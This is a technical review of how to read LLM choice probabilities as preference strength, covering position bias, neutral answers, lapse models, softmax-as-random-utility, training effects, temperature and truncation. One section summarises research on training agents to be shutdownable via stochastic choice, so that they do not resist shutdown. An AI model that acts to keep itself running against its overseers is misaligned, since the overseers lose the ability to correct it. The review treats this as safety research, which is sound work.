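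These results show that GPT-4o was reading the options and that the car and $3,000 were close in value for it. They don't show that it was indifferent, because a small preference combined with a stronger pull toward "A" would give the same answers.

*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) gives an example with two options worth 5.0 and 5.1 and a bonus of 0.2 for whichever comes first. At temperature 0, the first option always wins, so the model looks indifferent across both orders. With some noise in the bonus, the better option wins from second place more often than it loses from first place, and it gets 62.5% of choices over both orders.

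Researchers looked for preferences hidden by option order in GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. The models chose between wall colors for a child's room, grouped into four levels of quality. At temperature 0, the models chose by position at least 98% of the time in all twelve combinations of model and quality level. At temperature 1, they showed a statistically significant preference for a color in eight of the twelve. In those eight, the order had been hiding a preference, so the model could choose the option it otherwise liked less. The other four results could reflect indifference or a preference too small to detect.

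This seems to conflict with PriceBench, where raising the temperature revealed almost nothing, but the two studies used different tasks and had only one model in common, Llama 3 8B. The same model can also behave differently on different tasks. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, but in PriceBench it chose the hotel listed earlier only about 60% of the time.

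A researcher can test whether the model is paying attention to the options by making one of them steadily better, as with the car and the money. If the model eventually chooses the better option in both orders, the original choice was close. If it keeps choosing the same position however large the difference becomes, its answers are not evidence of what it prefers.

### Neutral answers and changes of wording

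Researchers can also let a model report no preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, did this to re-examine a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. GPT-4o favored some countries over others when they asked it to compare 11 countries in pairs on a four-point scale without a neutral answer. When they used a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer in every comparison.

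GPT-4o could have given the neutral answers because it values the lives equally, in which case the forced answers exaggerate trivial differences, or because it was trained to avoid controversial judgments. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, cites the instability that Khan and colleagues found but still uses forced choices, arguing that they reveal leanings that otherwise stay hidden. Noise is a poor explanation for a stable ranking on the four-point scale, because random answers alone would not consistently favor particular countries.

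How often a model gives neutral answers may also depend on its general style of answering. In *Mind the Gap*, 24 models gave neutral answers at rates from 48.2% to 100% when asked to state their preferences. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "Depends", which could mean that it needed more information rather than that it valued the options equally.

Khan and colleagues also asked five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the response scale or asked for a written answer instead of a number. The average change in a model's answers was often larger than the typical difference between countries in the human data.

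Despite the paper's title, most of this variation comes from the format of the question rather than from chance, since the survey experiments used temperature 0. Repeating one version of the question, even thousands of times, would not reveal it, but pooling several versions could produce a split. If a model always chose the kayak under seven wordings and the horse under three others, the pooled result would be 70–30 with no randomness in any answer.

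### Separating lapses from preferences

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate lapses and preferences together. For a choice between two options with no later consequences, their Preference-Behavior Model reduces to

P(A) = ε/2 + (1 − ε) × σ(β × gap + b × r)

where ε is the share of lapses and β is the precision, which measures how closely choices follow the utility gap. The term b is a tendency to repeat the previous choice, with r equal to 1 if that choice was A, −1 if it was B and 0 if there was none. A model with no preference, no lapses and b = 0.85 would repeat its previous choice 70% of the time. Repetition can't affect runs that each start in a fresh context, but it matters when a model makes several choices in one conversation.

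The researchers applied the full model to three games, which involved contributing to a shared benefit, preventing a shared loss and using a shared resource. In each round, a language model chose a number from 0 to 10 while a scripted partner followed a rule stated in the prompt. The utilities covered the language model's own earnings, the partner's earnings, inequality and the environment. Two more parameters described how far ahead the language model planned and how much it discounted the future.

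Researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B with 24 persona prompts and with no persona. For each combination of model, persona and game, they ran 100 scenarios ten times each and another 400 once each. The repeated scenarios show how much choices vary when nothing changes, and the other 400 show how choices vary with the stakes.

The researchers tested the fit on scenarios they had left out when estimating the parameters. The joint model predicted choices in these scenarios better than a perfect planner with the preferences described in the persona prompt. It also beat, by a smaller margin, a model that kept those preferences and fitted only the behavioral parameters. A model that fitted the preferences but assumed almost error-free choices also predicted worse than the joint model. The fitted preferences and behavioral parameters therefore both captured something that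 carried over to new scenarios.

The model can predict choices better and still separate preference from error incorrectly. In the formula, doubling every utility gap and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Abels and colleagues fix the scale by making the sizes of the main preference weights add up to one, so they can estimate the relative importance of different goals but not the absolute strength of a preference.

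A strong preference with frequent lapses can also produce the same split as a weaker preference with fewer lapses. The table shows four combinations that produce a 70–30 split between the kayak and the horse, and the split each would produce if the utility gap were three times as large.

| Lapse rate | Split when the model doesn't lapse | β × gap | Kayak's share after the gap triples |
|---|---|---|---|
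| 0% | 70–30 | 0.85 | 93% |
| 20% | 75–25 | 1.10 | 87% |
| 40% | 83–17 | 1.61 | 80% |
| 60% | 100–0 | Very large | 70% |

Researchers can't distinguish these combinations by repeating the original question, however many times they ask it, but they can by asking questions with larger gaps, so the 500 scenarios vary the stakes. In the games, a model that contributes little may not care about its partner, or it may care but fail to consider later rounds. When the choices fit both explanations, the result depends partly on the researchers' starting assumptions, which favor careful planning and few lapses.

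The estimates also changed with the setting. In one-off choices without a persona, all three models gave about equal weight to their own and the other person's earnings, but in the games they gave almost no weight to their partner's. Estimates from the one-off choices also underpredicted the models' own earnings in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't fully explain the difference. Abels and colleagues caution that estimating preferences and errors together doesn't establish a unique way to separate them.

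## When does a choice probability measure strength of preference?

Suppose a researcher has asked the kayak question hundreds of times, balanced the order of the options and ruled out lapses, and the model still chooses the kayak in 70% of runs. On the weak-preference reading, the 70% measures how much more the model values the kayak. A share of 60% would mean a smaller gap in utility, and 90% a larger one. The way language models sample their answers seems to support this reading, because it uses the same arithmetic as a random-utility model.

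### Sampling as utility plus noise

Buchanan and Foster prove that drawing a token by the softmax rule gives the same frequencies as adding a random amount to every logit and taking the token with the highest total:

total(i) = u(i) + T × g(i)

Here u(i) is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and each g(i) is a separate draw from the standard Gumbel distribution. Such a draw is below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)).

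The kayak example shows why this works. The temperature is 1, the kayak's logit is 0.85 above the horse's, and all other tokens are negligible. The kayak wins if the horse's noise is less than the kayak's noise plus 0.85. If the kayak's noise is g, this happens with probability exp(−exp(−g − 0.85)). Since exp(−0.85) is about 3/7, one can write the probability as exp(−3t/7), where t stands for exp(−g). The kayak's noise is random too, so the last step is to average over it. With Gumbel noise, t has the density exp(−t), and integrating from zero to infinity gives

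P(A) = ∫ exp(−t) × exp(−3t/7) dt = 1 / (1 + 3/7) = 0.70

Each further token j would add exp((u(j) − u(A))/T) to the denominator, which leads back to the softmax rule.

Economists call this the conditional logit model when they apply it to people, whose utilities they have to infer from choices. A researcher can read a language model's logits directly if its weights are published. The noise in a person's choices stands for things like errors of judgment, whereas in a language model the sampling program adds it after the network has computed the logits.

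The proof holds for every token a model produces, including tokens that express no choice. After "So long and thanks for", the probabilities of 44% for "all" and 33% for "the" correspond to a logit gap of 0.29, but nobody would say the model slightly prefers "all". The gap reflects how English sentences tend to continue. A gap between "A" and "B" could similarly reflect a habit of answering "A", or how often people write about kayaks.

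To count as a preference, the gap has to stay consistent when the question changes. Buchanan and Foster express this requirement as

logit = κ × utility + constant

where κ (kappa) converts utility into logits and has to be the same in every prompt. The constant can differ between prompts, but it is the same for all tokens in one prompt and cancels out. Nothing about the softmax rule guarantees that a model's logits fit this equation, so they tested whether they do.

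### Twelve models choose between portfolios

The twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). Returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster read the logits of the seven open-weight models. For the other five, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they mostly repeated each question 20 to 50 times at temperature 1. They also swapped the options and averaged the log-odds from the two orders, except when testing for position bias.

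They ran six tests, named after axioms of utility theory, with a score of 1 for a perfect result.

| Test | What it checks | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers only with the permitted letters | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal shares | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk gets the larger share | 1.000 for all |
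| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 0.857–1.000 |
| Continuity | As one portfolio gradually improves, its share passes through 50% | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score, and the other eleven models scored at least 0.957. The models therefore ranked the portfolios consistently, but this is limited evidence about the strength of their preferences, because the tests for monotonicity and transitivity depend only on which option gets more than half the probability. A model can pass both with splits of 51–49. The estimates for Llama 3.1 8B imply that it would choose a portfolio with a 12% return and a 15% standard deviation over one with an 11% return and a 20% standard deviation only about 52% of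 the time, even though the first is better in both respects.

The size of the logit gaps is better evidence for the graded reading. Buchanan and Foster fitted a simple utility function to each model that rises with a portfolio's expected return and falls with a measure of its risk. In the open-weight models, this function explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the gaps. The gaps grew roughly in proportion to the differences between portfolios, as they should if they measure strength of preference.

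Researchers can also train a model so that its choice probabilities reflect strength of preference. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B so that each one's log-odds would match the utility gaps implied by a chosen level of risk aversion. On new questions, the estimated risk aversion was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. The training also raised κ from 0.039 to 1.00 in one copy and 0.72 in the other, so the same utility gap produced a much more lopsided split.

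### A stable order with unstable strengths

The models did worst on the two tests that depend on exact odds. Most models strongly favored one letter when the two portfolios were identical. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way.

Averaging the two orders corrects for this bias in the other comparisons, but not for the effect of a third option. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding a portfolio worse than both others should take a few choices from each and leave the odds between them unchanged. Gemma 4 31B's score of 0.122 corresponds to a change of about 2.7 in the log-odds, which would turn a 70–30 split into 97–3 or 13–87, depending on the direction of the change. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score, 0.920, which corresponds to a change of 0.16 and would turn 70–30 into 73–27 or 67–33.

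Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of options stays fairly stable, while the intensity of its preferences is unstable, mainly when the model is close to indifferent. For some models, a 70–30 split is close enough to indifference that the order can reverse too. If adding an option that nobody should choose can move the split this much, the 70% measures strength of preference only for one particular set of options.

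### Utilities for 500 outcomes

*Utility Engineering* applies the graded reading to a much wider range of outcomes than portfolios. Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models on their list of 500 outcomes. Since the list has nearly 125,000 possible pairs, they used a procedure that picks the most informative pairs to ask about next. They then fitted a Thurstonian model in which every outcome has its own average utility μ and its own variance σ²:

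P(A) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of zero into 50% and larger gaps into higher shares.

Mazeika and colleagues take the average as the value the model places on the outcome. The variance includes the effect of anything that makes the answers inconsistent, such as changes in framing. Outcomes can have different variances, so a 70–30 split doesn't always mean that two averages are close together compared with other pairs. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 2, the horse 1 and the bicycle 0. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the kayak and bicycle and 1.84 for the horse. The kayak then beats the horse 70–30 and the horse beats the bicycle 70–30, but the kayak beats the bicycle 99.8% of the time. With equal variances, it would do so about 85% of the time. Unequal variances can also break strong stochastic transitivity.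 Under this rule, if the kayak usually beats the horse and the horse usually beats the bicycle, the kayak must beat the bicycle at a rate no lower than either of those.

Larger models gave more decisive answers, and the fitted utilities described their choices better. The probability of a preference cycle fell below 1% in the largest. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

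Less noise could explain part of this trend. If the kayak beats the horse 70–30, the horse beats the bicycle 70–30 and the kayak beats the bicycle 84–16, drawing one answer for each pair produces a cycle about 15% of the time. Tripling every logit gap reduces this to about 1%, without changing the order of the options or the relative sizes of the gaps. Fewer cycles can therefore mean that a model has the same utilities but makes less noisy choices. The largest models' utilities would still be just as coherent, but the claim that smaller models lack coherent utilities would be weaker.

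Mazeika and colleagues also treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, the ability to rank any two outcomes. By that measure, a 70–30 split suggests that the model hasn't fully formed a preference. In the Thurstonian fit, the same split is a preference with a small gap in utility.

Even a clear preference in forced choices may have little influence on a model's other behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, utilities fitted to seven models' choices predicted an average of 94.4% of their held-out choices. The researchers then told the models that a sponsor would fund an outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges preferred work done for a high-utility outcome to work done for a low-utility one in 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since work written with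 an added instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. The utilities measured how strongly the models tended to choose an outcome when asked, but that tendency didn't translate into effort to bring the outcome about.

### What training contributes to the split

Training offers another way to explain the size of a logit gap. Developers often start from a base model, which has learned to predict text, and train it to earn a reward while penalizing it for moving too far from its original probabilities. For a choice between two options, let q be the base model's probability of choosing the kayak and p the trained model's. Training then aims to maximize

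p × r(A) + (1 − p) × r(B) − w × [p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for the two answers and w is the weight of the penalty. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + (r(A) − r(B))/w

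The trained model's log-odds are thus the base model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by the penalty weight. Very different combinations of these three values can produce a 70–30 split. The examples in the table use a penalty weight of 0.1.

| Base model's split, kayak–horse | Reward for the kayak minus reward for the horse | How training led to 70–30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.085 | It created a lean toward the kayak |
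| 70–30 | 0 | It changed nothing |
| 30–70 | 0.169 | It reversed a lean toward the horse |
| 90–10 | −0.135 | It weakened a lean toward the kayak |

In the first row, the 70% measures a reward gap. In the second row, the 70% only shows how the base model continued the text, as with "all" and "the". In the last row, the trained model mostly chooses the kayak even though the reward favored the horse.

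Even when the split comes entirely from the reward, its size depends on the penalty weight. Developers often fit rewards to human comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, if 70% of raters prefer an answer about kayaks to the alternative, its reward is 0.85 higher. If the base model is split 50–50 between the two answers, a penalty weight of 1 would reproduce the raters' 70–30 split. A weight of 0.1 would make the log-odds ten times as large, and the trained model would choose the kayak answer more than 99.9% of the time.

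A researcher with access to both the base and trained models can subtract the base model's log-odds from the trained model's to find what training added. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, similarly treats the log of the ratio between the trained and original probabilities as an implicit reward. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) notes that summing this reward over all the tokens of an answer makes the reward gap depend partly on length, and uses the average per token instead. The sum and the average are the same for a one-letter answer, but they can differ when a model reasons first.

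The formula describes the best possible result of training on one prompt. Real training may stop before reaching that result. A model has also probably never received a reward for choosing between a kayak and a horse, in which case its answer depends on how it generalizes from other rewards. The starting model may have gone through earlier rounds of reward training too, so its 70–30 split may not come only from text frequencies.

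### Does choosing at random show the lack of a preference?

Some researchers reject the idea that a choice probability measures strength of preference. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) say that an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would always choose X over Y. If it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y, it lacks a preference between them. By this definition, a model that splits 70–30 between two options lacks even a weak preference for the one it chooses more often.

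They argue that this matches how we talk about people. If someone chooses X over Y every time, we tend to say that they prefer X, but if they choose X only 60% of the time, we tend to say that they have no preference. The definition also suits their aim of training agents that don't resist being shut down. They want an agent to have no preference about how long it runs, so that it won't give anything up to make a longer or shorter run more likely.

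The strict definition is awkward for language models because softmax sampling gives every token some probability at any temperature above zero, so a model sampled that way never strictly prefers anything. At temperature 0, the same network would strictly prefer one option in nearly every pair. Thornley and colleagues have a related reason for avoiding softmax sampling over estimated values in their own agents. The agents would keep choosing every action with some probability, including actions they should learn to avoid entirely.

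The definition also treats 99–1 and 50–50 splits alike. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, discuss a person who chooses x over y 99% of the time. This person could be indifferent and break ties in a strange way, but more plausibly they prefer x and occasionally make a mistake or change their mood.

Their formal results show that the same choice frequencies can fit different preferences. Any chooser who gives every option a positive probability could be randomizing only between equally good options, so a softmax chooser could be indifferent between everything. But choices that follow the Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options, could also come from someone who has a complete ranking and sometimes tries a worse option, while choosing better options more often. On this second account, the 70% share shows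 that the chooser ranks the kayak above the horse.

A split can also arise because training rewarded it directly. Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button made the run longer. Each agent played 64 rounds in the same grid, and the reward for coins shrank if the agent had often chosen the same run length in earlier rounds. For example, after five long runs and one short one, the next reward would be multiplied by 0.81 for another long run and by 1.23 for a short one. The agents learned to vary the run length while still collecting coins effectively at each length.

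Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that agents trained in this way keep randomizing no matter how many more coins the longer run offers, which makes them less useful. Such an agent's split doesn't measure how much better one option is, because it would be the same whether the longer run offered one extra coin or a thousand.

### Testing with a small improvement

Someone with no preference between two options may be indifferent, meaning they consider the options equally good, or may be unable to compare them, as with two careers that are good in different ways. Philosophers and economists distinguish these cases by slightly improving one option, a change Thornley and colleagues call a sweetening. If a person is indifferent between a kayak and a horse, adding a paddle to the kayak should make them prefer the kayak. If they can't compare the two, they can prefer the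 kayak with the paddle to the kayak without it and still have no preference between either kayak and the horse.

The same test can help to identify a weak preference. Suppose a model with a weak preference chooses an improved kayak or horse over the plain version 95% of the time. A model that is indifferent between the kayak and the horse, or can't compare them, always chooses the improved version over the plain one, but splits 70–30 when it has no preference.

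| Kayak's share | Against the horse | With a paddle, against the horse | Against the horse with a saddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference | 70% | 98% | 11% |
| Indifference | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| Incomparability | 70% | 70% | 70% |

An improvement that is too small can hide a weak preference. If the paddle were worth only 0.1 in log-odds, a 70% choice rate that reflected a weak preference would rise to 72%, which would be hard to distinguish from no change. Comparing the kayak with and without its paddle doesn't fully establish that the improvement is large enough, because even a tiny advantage is easy to see when everything else is the same. It is safer to try improvements of increasing size.

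This is easy to do with money. In the earlier example from *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o valued a car at somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000, and a researcher could test the amounts in between. If the model switched from the car to the money within a narrow range around $3,000, it could compare the two quite precisely. If its answers stayed evenly split from $2,000 to $6,000, even though it always chose $6,000 over $2,000, the car and the money would be incomparable over that range.

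Buchanan and Foster's results suggest there is little such range in portfolio choices, since the logit gaps in open-weight models changed steadily with risk and return. But portfolios described by two numbers each are unusually easy to compare, so the result may not apply to choices between, say, honesty and kindness.

A persona mixture can also produce the result in the bottom row of the table. If 30% of runs come from a persona that firmly prefers the horse, adding a paddle to the kayak won't change the choices in those runs, and the kayak's share will stay at 70%. The test can therefore provide evidence against a single graded preference, but it doesn't show whether the model finds the options incomparable or switches between personas.

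### Letting models answer "equal" or "depends"

A more direct approach is to let models report that they have no preference. *Mind the Gap* did this for 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The researchers ranked the values twice, first by asking 24 models to compare them in the abstract and then by what the models did in 3,000 moral dilemmas. They measured how closely the two rankings agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none.

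When the models had to choose one value or action every time, agreement between their rankings from the abstract comparisons and their choices in the dilemmas varied widely. It rose substantially when the abstract comparisons allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends" and the ranking left those answers out. For Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Many of the forced answers were apparently poor guides to how the model would act. The comparisons in which the model took a side without having to were better guides to its choices in the dilemmas.

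Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well had the opposite effect, lowering agreement to around zero or below for many models. Some Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma, which left too few decisions to rank the values reliably. The low agreement therefore doesn't show that the models acted against their stated values.

These results suggest that some splits in forced choices come from pairs on which the model has no settled preference. They can't show how many, because the models answered deterministically and produced no 70–30 splits. A researcher could test this by asking about the same pairs with and without a neutral option, then checking whether the pairs that split 70–30 are the ones that get neutral answers.

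Models may also overuse neutral answers. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested how well models work out other people's preferences from partial information. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognize unanswerable questions, but it led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that answer even when the information was sufficient. If a model does the same with its own preferences, its neutral answers will overstate how often it has no preference. The small-improvement test provides a check, since a model that answers "Equal" should change its answer when one option gets better.

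### Comparing strengths across models

Two models that both choose the kayak 70% of the time prefer it equally strongly only if a utility gap of a given size has the same effect on both models' choices. Buchanan and Foster's estimates of κ show that this effect can differ greatly between models. For five of their models, the table gives the utility advantage, in percentage points of expected return, that would produce a 70–30 split, and the split that a two-point advantage would produce.

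| Model | κ | Advantage behind a 70–30 split | Split for a two-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.6 points | 95–5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 0.8 points | 89–11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 2.2 points | 68–32 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.284 | 3.0 points | 64–36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 21.7 points | 52–48 |

Gemma 4 may care more about returns than Llama 3.1 8B does, or it may care equally and express its preferences with less noise. A researcher can't tell which from the choices, because they determine only the product of κ and the utilities, as with the precision β in Abels and colleagues' model. If a company doesn't disclose its model's temperature, a researcher can't separate κ from the temperature either. Thurstonian utilities also lack a fixed scale. Multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves the predicted choice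 probabilities unchanged, so a utility gap of 1 in one language model isn't comparable to a gap of 1 in another.

The difference in scale also affects the third-option test. Measured in log-odds, the added portfolio changed Gemma 4's choices far more than Llama 3.1 8B's. Converted into expected return, the change was about 1.8 points for Gemma 4 and 4.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B, so Gemma 4, which had the worst score, was the steadier of the two by this measure.

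Ratios avoid the problem because κ cancels out, as in Kireyev's hotel study. A researcher can compare how much return each model would give up to reduce risk by a given amount. By this measure, the most risk-averse of the twelve models was nearly four times as risk-averse as the least. For the kayak and the horse, a researcher could find how much money to offer with the horse so that each model chose the kayak half the time. These amounts would be comparable between models to the extent that both value money equally.

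Comparisons within a single model also depend on a common scale. Buchanan and Foster assume that κ stays the same across portfolio questions. If a model's answers are noisier for moral dilemmas than for household goods, a 70–30 split on a dilemma could reflect a larger utility gap than an 80–20 split between a kayak and a horse.

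## How do temperature and truncation change the strength of preference that is inferred?

Buchanan and Foster kept the temperature at 1 when they estimated preferences from sampled portfolio choices. Other studies use 0, 0.7 or the developer's default, and the same logits give a different split at each setting.

### One-token answers

For a one-token answer, the log-odds are the logit gap divided by the temperature. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, which squares the odds, so a 70–30 split (odds of 7 to 3) becomes about 84–16 (odds of 49 to 9). The table shows the effect on three different splits.

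| Temperature | Slight lean | The kayak and the horse | Strong lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53–47 | 60–40 | 77–23 |
| 1 | 55–45 | 70–30 | 92–8 |
| 0.5 | 60–40 | 84–16 | 99–1 |
| 0.2 | 73–27 | 99–1 | Almost exactly 100–0 |
| 0 | 100–0 | 100–0 | 100–0 |

A reported 60–40 split could come from the slight lean at temperature 0.5 or from the choice between the kayak and the horse at temperature 2, although the logit gap in the second case is more than four times as large. Temperature also affects measures of consistency. Lowering it from 1 to a third has the same effect as tripling every logit gap, which cut the rate of cycles from 15% to about 1% in an earlier example.

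A researcher who knows the temperature can undo its effect by multiplying the observed log-odds by the temperature. An 84–16 split at temperature 0.5 has log-odds of about 1.7, and half of that is about 0.85, which corresponds to a 70–30 split at temperature 1. This works badly at low temperatures because the minority answer becomes rare. At temperature 0.2, a model that would split 70–30 at temperature 1 has about a 24% chance of choosing the kayak in all 100 runs, and the log-odds of a 100–0 split are infinite.

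Assuming the wrong temperature distorts the estimate of κ. In Buchanan and Foster's estimates, a two-point advantage in expected return gives a 68–32 split for GPT-4o at temperature 1, and would give 82–18 at 0.5. Someone who assumed the temperature was still 1 would estimate κ at 0.76 instead of 0.38, and might conclude that GPT-4o gives returns twice as much weight as it does. The estimate of its risk aversion would still be right, because that is a ratio.

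Raising the temperature makes rare answers easier to observe, but it also makes invalid answers more common. Suppose "A" has a probability of 69.3% at temperature 1, "B" has 29.7%, and 100,000 other tokens share the last 1% equally. At temperature 2, about 96% of the probability goes to the other tokens. If the researcher discards those answers, the rest split 60–40, as a 70–30 split at temperature 1 should. If each invalid answer counts as half a vote for each option, the measured split is 50.4–49.6.

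The rule also applies to each order of the options separately, so lowering the temperature can make a preference look weaker. The model in the earlier example always chooses the kayak when it comes first and chooses it 40% of the time when it comes second, for a pooled share of 70%. At temperature 0.5, the 40% falls to 31% and the pooled share to 65%. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the first option, and the pooled share is 50%.

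### Truncation

Many programs also drop unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The program then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

With top-p at 0.9, a model that would split 92–8 gives 100–0, because "A" alone reaches 0.9. A 70–30 split survives, because "A" reaches only 0.7. But if the program first applies a temperature of 0.3, 70–30 becomes 94–6, and truncation then removes the 6%. Any temperature below about 0.39 leads to the same removal. A program that truncates before applying the temperature of 0.3 would keep both letters and give 94–6.

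Truncation is a bigger problem than temperature because its effect can't be undone. With a top-p of 0.9, an 89–11 split is unchanged, but a 91–9 split becomes 100–0, which looks the same as a preference a thousand times stronger. Even settings that seem mild can have this effect. Kireyev used a top-p of 0.95 in his check at temperature 0.7. If the program applied the temperature first, any one-letter choice more lopsided than about 89–11 at temperature 1 would have come out as 100–0.

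A dataset full of 100–0 splits also makes utilities hard to estimate. If one rule predicts every choice, larger utility gaps always fit better, so there is no best finite estimate. This happened in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, which asked models to choose hotel rooms for a user. When the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the cheaper room every time, and the researchers couldn't estimate how it valued anything else. The prompt caused those one-sided choices, at temperature 0, but heavy truncation can produce equally one-sided data from much weaker preferences.

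### When other text comes before the answer

So far, lowering the temperature has always favored the more probable answer to each prompt. This may not hold when the model writes other text before its answer, because temperature acts on each token and not on the answer as a whole.

Suppose the model explains its choice between the kayak and the horse before giving it, and the first word of the explanation determines which it chooses. Explanations that end with the kayak open with one of ten words, such as "Paddling", "Rivers" or "Storage", each with a probability of 7%. Explanations that end with the horse always open with "Riding", which has a probability of 30%. At temperature 1, the model chooses the kayak 70% of the time. But "Riding" is the most probable first word, so at temperature 0 the model always chooses the horse.

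At temperatures in between, the kayak's share is

P(A) = 10 × 0.07^(1/T) / (10 × 0.07^(1/T) + 0.30^(1/T))

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before they are rescaled to sum to 1. The ten kayak openings then have a combined weight of 0.049 against 0.09 for "Riding", so the model chooses the horse about 65% of the time. The horse becomes the majority choice when the temperature falls below about 0.63.

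Lapses can respond to temperature in a third way. Suppose the model opens with "Randomly" in 60% of runs and then picks either letter with equal probability, and in the other 40% it opens with "Paddling" and chooses the kayak. This is the earlier lapse example, except that the model now writes that it is choosing at random. As the temperature falls, "Randomly" becomes more common and the kayak's share drops toward 50%. The table compares the three cases, with each option listed first in half the runs.

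| Temperature | One-letter answer | Ten openings for the kayak, one for the horse | "Randomly" in 60% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 83% | 72% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 56% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 35% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 1% | 56% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

*Kayak's share of choices*

Truncation can also reverse a majority. With top-p at 0.5 and temperature at 1, the program keeps "Riding" and only three of the kayak openings, so the horse gets 59% of choices. If the model instead answered with one letter and favored the kayak 70–30, the same setting would turn that split into 100–0.

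These examples are deliberately extreme. Real explanations have many branching points, and one that opens with "Riding" may still end with the kayak. Some evidence also suggests that reasoning first usually doesn't change the choice. In *GYROval*, models chose the same option with and without reasoning on 90–97% of items. The models were probably close to evenly split on the remaining items, which are the kind that would produce a 70–30 result.

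### Why sharpening doesn't reveal a persona mixture

The arithmetic doesn't support the idea that lowering the temperature would sharpen a weak preference but leave two personas with firm preferences appearing as often as before.

When the model answers with one letter, the network computes one logit gap per prompt. The gap could be 0.85 because one character slightly prefers the kayak, or because the network assigns 70% probability to the speaker being a character who would choose it. Sampling uses only the gap, so at temperature 0.5 it produces 84–16 in both cases.

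If the model writes text first, the opening words may determine which persona speaks. Suppose that at temperature 1, a kayak-loving persona appears in 70% of runs and always opens with "Paddling", while a horse-loving one appears in 30% and always opens with "Riding". At temperature 0.5, the split becomes 84% to 16%, just as it would if a single weak preference had sharpened. If the kayak-loving persona's 70% were instead divided equally among ten openings, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would make the horse-loving persona more common. A single character with a weak preference for the kayak could also have ten ways of opening, and would produce the same reversal.

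If lowering the temperature changes a 70–30 split to 84–16, the researcher has confirmed how the sampling works but learned nothing about personas. A fall in the 70% share toward 50% is more informative, because it suggests that the model has a position bias or that the text it writes before answering leads to each option about equally often.

### Checks that compare rankings

Several studies have reported that temperature makes little difference, but most tested whether it changes how the options rank, not how strongly the model prefers one to another. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the choices of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at several temperatures. For each model, the average utilities from any two temperatures correlated above 0.99.

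Correlation doesn't depend on scale. If a kayak, a horse and a bicycle have utilities of 1.69, 0.85 and 0 at temperature 1, halving the temperature doubles them to 3.39, 1.69 and 0. The two sets correlate perfectly, but the model now chooses the kayak over the horse 84–16 instead of 70–30. The result is therefore good evidence that temperature preserves the order and relative spacing of the 500 outcomes, but not evidence of how strong the preferences are, because the correlation would be just as high whether temperature had no effect or multiplied every gap by the same factor.

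*GYROval* compared temperature 0 with the settings that vendors recommend. None of the eleven models' scores differed significantly between the two on either of the benchmark's cultural axes. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.925. Cultural scores combine the answers to many questions, so lowering the temperature can raise the scores on some questions and lower them on others without changing the total much.

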